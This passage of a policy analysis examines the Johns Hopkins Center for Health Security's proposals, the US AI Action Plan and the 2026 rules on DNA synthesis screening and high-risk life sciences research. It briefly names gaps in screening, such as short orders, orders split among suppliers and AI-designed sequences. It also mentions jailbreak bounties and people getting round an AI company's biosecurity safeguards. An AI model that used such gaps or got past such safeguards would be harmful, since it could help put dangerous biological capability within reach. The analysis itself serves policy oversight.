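The Action Plan encourages developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and recommends helping smaller businesses adopt them. Hopkins thought those businesses would probably use models that had not been trained on dangerous biological data. But leaving risky data out of training does not protect anyone for long if the data are public, because a user can download the model and train it further. Hopkins therefore wanted CAISI to set standards for access to dangerous datasets before the government promoted open-weight biological models.

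Sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands could produce useful training data for medicine, but the collection might include pathogens that could cause an epidemic. The Center suggested leaving those out or restricting access to them according to their sensitivity. GISAID, an international database of influenza sequences, already verifies its users. The Center also questioned whether the United States should publish the collection, since adversaries could train their own models on it.

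The White House wanted to invest in automated laboratories that run experiments on instructions sent over the internet. These laboratories reduce the skill needed to do an experiment, so they could help the novice whom the Center worries about. They could also generate large datasets for training dangerous models. They have limited means of confirming what is in the samples customers send. The Center wanted rules on checking samples, vetting customers and logging experiments in place before the government built a national network.

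The Center also took a firmer line on regulation in the guide. It returned to model weights, which its March submission had left out, asking for guidance on protecting them from theft and for export controls on the weights of a narrow class of biological models. It also wanted CAISI to set access rules for dangerous datasets that scientists would have to follow to receive federal funding.

### Did the submission influence the plan?

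Hopkins did not claim that the Center caused any provision to appear, and officials could have drawn most of the biosecurity provisions from existing government documents. In her guide, she noted that the funding condition and the enforcement language mirror Executive Order 14292, that testing by CAISI follows from its June announcement and resembles a Biden-era national security memorandum, and that the testbeds resemble a provision of Biden's revoked AI order.

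The government also received other comments on the same risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned OSTP in March that frontier models would probably be able to synthesise deadly pathogens within a few years. In *Public Comment*, Carter and Teran of NTI asked the government to strengthen the screening framework and update it every two years, give AISI a larger role, and promote screening abroad. The Action Plan also calls for working with allies to get screening adopted internationally, which the Center's submission had not requested.

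EBRC's comments are closer still to the Action Plan. In March, EBRC (2025) asked for a way to verify how well suppliers screen. That is closer to the Action Plan's rejection of attestation than the Center's defence of the existing Framework is. EBRC asked the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to host AI testbeds, and the Action Plan assigns testbeds to the same two agencies. It also proposed a partnership in which biotechnology organisations would voluntarily share data on threats. These resemblances do not establish that EBRC influenced the plan, because the testbeds had a precedent in Biden's order and Trump's May order had already required "verifiable" screening.

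Stronger evidence would come from the drafting process, such as a provision added to a draft after an official circulated the Center's submission, an internal memo crediting the Center, or a drafter's recollection of using its text. The published plan could also have contained a clue, such as an unusual proposal or a mistake that appeared in only one response. The Center gave a mistaken funding range for AISI, but the Action Plan does not repeat it.

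The White House adopted none of the Center's more distinctive proposals, which were priority for mass-casualty risks, certification of evaluators and guidance for computational research. The proposals it did adopt were mostly ones that other groups had also made or that the government had already decided on. The submission may still have helped persuade an official that biology belonged in the Action Plan, but there is no way to tell from the published text.

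Even a memo crediting the Center might not refer to its March submission, because the Center wrote to OSTP again on 29 May about a separate plan for federal AI research. In *Response to Request for Information*, Hopkins and Inglesby (2025) repeated the case for data, computing and skilled people, and asked the government to focus its safety research on threats such as biological weapons. They also proposed government investment in AI start-ups. The Action Plan promised a new research plan that would give priority to making AI systems easier to understand and control, but it did not adopt the request to focus on biosecurity.

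## What the government had done by December 2026

In November 2026 the government replaced the 2024 Framework, which the Center had asked it to keep, with a much stricter screening policy. It had done far less in public about the Center's main request, for tests that AI developers could use to find out whether their models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe.

### The missed deadline and the push for a law

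Executive Order 14292 gave OSTP until 3 August 2025 to revise or replace the 2024 Framework. OSTP missed the deadline, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* pointed out that this left it unclear which standards applied. The Framework's stricter rules for suppliers were due to start on 13 October 2026. The White House issued a replacement for the Framework on 5 November, 15 months late.

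The Center had asked the government to give buyers an extra couple of months and to state publicly that the Framework still stood. Instead, for a year and a half, buyers knew the government meant to change the Framework but not what would replace it.

During the wait, on 3 June 2026, a group of life scientists, technologists, security specialists and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter.

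It cost the AI executives little to support a duty that would fall on another industry. The DNA companies' support is more telling, because they would have to do the screening. It also counts against the Center's claim that screening is good for business, since a company that wins customers by screening has no need of a law that makes its rivals screen too. The 2026 screening policy itself acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

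Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed such a law in the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and tests in which people try to get a dangerous order past the checks. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* presents the bill as one of several with support from both parties. House members introduced their own bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August 2026. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

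Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and the next Congress to pass the combined bill early in its term.

### How the 2026 screening policy works

Like the 2024 Framework, the new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The main change is how suppliers get approved.

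Under the 2024 Framework, a supplier could attest to screening with commercial software, open-source software or a system it had written itself, as the Center for Health Security (2025) explained in its guide for suppliers. The Center told suppliers to apply NIST's standards "where available".

Under the 2026 policy, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. A screener is a system that compares the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones, and an outside company can provide it. NIST will write the standards for screeners and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test the screeners and the suppliers' own checks by trying to defeat them.

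The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep its screening records, including its exchanges with customers, for at least eight years. The health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of "Adherent Suppliers" that meet the conditions, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the CITI Program, a company that trains research staff in compliance. Laboratories can then look up a supplier instead of relying on its declaration.

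The 2024 Framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new policy, the screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will set common procedures and time limits for these reports.

The rule for benchtop synthesisers is stricter too. The 2026 policy requires a machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and lets it work offline only in limited circumstances and under conditions NIST has verified.

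The penalties are the same as in the May 2025 order and include the loss of federal funding. The government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027.

| | 2024 Framework | Action Plan, July 2025 | 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Institutions with federal funding for scientific research | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
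| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own declaration | Enforcement instead of voluntary attestation | A NIST-verified screener and a public list of suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Machine checks each sequence, from October 2026 | Machines must have robust screening | Machine refuses jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Information about suspicious orders | Suppliers report to the authorities | Suppliers also share data on customers | Screeners and suppliers report to the authorities |

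The two policies use the number 50 differently. In the 2024 Framework, it was the length of each stretch that, from October 2026, software would compare with known sequences, while in the new policy it is the length of the shortest order that a supplier must screen.

The White House kept the funding condition that the Center had defended but dropped self-attestation. The new policy has NIST test the screeners and suppliers, whereas the Action Plan had left open who would check them. But the policy is narrower than the Action Plan in that it again applies only to life sciences funding.

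**Data sharing between suppliers.** The Action Plan promised a way for suppliers to share information about suspect customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the CITI Program both describe the new policy as including reports to the government, but neither mentions an exchange between suppliers. The FBI could connect suspicious orders if different companies reported them, but it would miss an order split among suppliers into parts that each looked harmless.

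The new role for screeners might help because, if several suppliers used the same outside screener, its operator could in principle compare their orders and notice parts that fit together. That would depend on what NIST's standards require and on whether suppliers let the operator combine their customers' data.

### Gaps in the policy

Specialists who spoke to the journal *Science* mostly welcomed the policy but saw several weaknesses, according to a Chinese-language summary, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought it would make DNA harder to misuse, but he was concerned that orders shorter than 50 base pairs escape screening and that a customer could split purchases among several suppliers.

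Esvelt also objected that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this an aspiration with no enforcement behind it. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, since they don't want to lose their federally funded customers and running two systems may be more trouble than running one. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening and could attract customers with bad intentions, so only a law can close that gap.

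The system also depends on NIST. If the agency is late in verifying screeners, suppliers cannot qualify, and the government will have to postpone the rule or leave laboratories with few places to buy. Endy pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". In its earlier work under Biden's order, NIST had left one set of screening specifications unfinished.

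NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect some new sequences of concern designed with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Tools that look for similarity to known pathogens and toxins have less evidence to work from when a design is new. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences.

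Gigi Gronvall, a senior scholar at the Center, raised the problem of benchtop synthesisers that laboratories already own. The policy applies only to new machines, so older ones remain outside the new controls until they wear out, as they presumably will. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require them to.

Gronvall also thought the policy focused too much on synthesis, since there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. She sees screening as one necessary measure among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in a pandemic of any cause.

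### Computer-based research

In March 2025 the Center asked for guidance extending the May 2024 policy on dual-use research to computational work. In April, its one-page brief on AI and biology suggested that Congress extend the oversight by law (Center for Health Security, 2025).

On 20 July 2026, the government replaced the May 2024 policy with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls into this category if it involves a biological agent, could have serious consequences for society, and has, or risks having, one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent review body will examine proposals that might meet this definition.

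The policy generally does not prohibit research done only on computers. For example, a scientist may use an AI model to design a more transmissible virus, even with government funding, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. If the scientist then proposes to make the virus, the policy applies in full.

There is a reasonable case for this line, because a design on a computer infects nobody, many designs would not work, and a rule covering all computational biology would burden much harmless research. But the Center was concerned that the design itself can be dangerous information, since someone else could use it to make the virus in a laboratory that ignores American funding rules. The policy addresses this risk in laboratory research, where scientists are told to consider "informational" risks and take steps to control sensitive findings,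 but it has no comparable guidance for purely computational research.

Under the policy, OSTP will instead convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements" in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a broader role, calling the group an oversight body that will review how people use the technology. The group might eventually recommend the guidance the Center wanted, but its assigned task doesn't require it to.

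The policy mostly doesn't cover companies either. It "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight. Under the policy, failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. A separate group of agencies will consider whether privately funded gain-of-function research needs new regulation or legislation.

### Testing AI models

Neither the screening policy nor the life sciences policy requires AI developers to test their models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the screening policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of biological design tools or AI models.

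The same brief, updated on 16 November 2026, surveys what government and industry have done about AI and biological risk. It describes the AI companies' own safety frameworks and NIST's work on DNA screening, which includes looking for ways to reduce the risks from AI design tools. It does not mention CAISI or any federal test suite for the biological capabilities of AI models. However, the brief is short, and the Action Plan gave part of this testing to national security agencies, which may not publish their work, so CAISI may have run tests that the brief does not mention.

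However, secret tests would not meet the Center's request, because AI companies can use a standard or a list of priority risks only if they can read it. Certification is also useless to a company that cannot find out who is certified.

Companies have meanwhile written rules for themselves. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. In June, Anthropic proposed that developers of the most advanced models should have to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. That would be more regulation than the Center had requested 15 months earlier.

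Congress has considered a larger role for NIST. One Senate bill, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes measures against using AI to develop biological and other weapons. Another, S. 4069, is closer to the Center's request for better data, and would direct NIST to set standards for making biological datasets ready for use in AI models. The administration has pursued the scientific side of the Center's agenda through the Genesis Mission, a programme it launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. Biotechnology is one of the programme's priority areas.

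### Had AI models become dangerous?

Developers soon became less confident in the Center's premise that frontier models could not yet enable large-scale biological harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to keep it from helping with biological and other weapons, because the company could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

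These decisions undermine the Center's plan to develop tests first and standards afterwards, because within four months of the submission two leading companies had to choose safeguards without a government standard. They do not show that the Center was wrong about the models of March 2025, since both decisions concerned later systems and both companies were acting on uncertainty.

By 2026 the companies were putting much of their effort into testing whether their safeguards would hold. OpenAI offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past ChatGPT's biological safeguards on many questions. In September Anthropic reported that people had got round some of its biosafety and biosecurity safeguards, including restrictions on access from certain regions. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. The incident is evidence that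 safeguards can fail, but not that a model has brought anyone closer to a weapon.

Opinion about the danger remained divided. Nextgov reports that the signatories of the June open letter, including people who run the leading AI companies, saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. Even they were warning about the future. The Congressional Research Service adds that a sequence designed by AI may not work, and that someone has to make and test it to find out. This is a good reason to doubt claims about designed pathogens. It is less reassuring about novices, who could use a chatbot's help to make a known pathogen without designing anything new.

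### The Center's later position on screening

The Center's researchers were already calling for much more than self-attestation before the new policy appeared. In a policy brief published online in August 2026, Mehta and Hopkins recommended enforceable screening requirements in the United States. They wanted the government to use its purchasing power, follow international standards, build on NIST's benchmarks and encourage more American companies to offer screening as a service. The November policy includes much of this, including funding conditions, outside screeners and a central role for NIST. But the brief came out less than three months before the policy, and the May 2025 order had already set this direction, so the similarities are weak evidence that the brief influenced the policy.

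Mehta and Hopkins saw unusual political support for screening from both parties and the industry. They also warned of deadlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. The second risk matters where companies sell the screening that the law or a funding rule requires.

Gronvall complained to *Science* that the policy applies only in the United States, but Mehta and Hopkins were more optimistic about its effect abroad. They argued that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow those rules to sell to American customers. The effect depends on how much of the American market the rules cover. Foreign suppliers can still sell to privately funded American laboratories without screening, unless Congress passes a law that covers every buyer.
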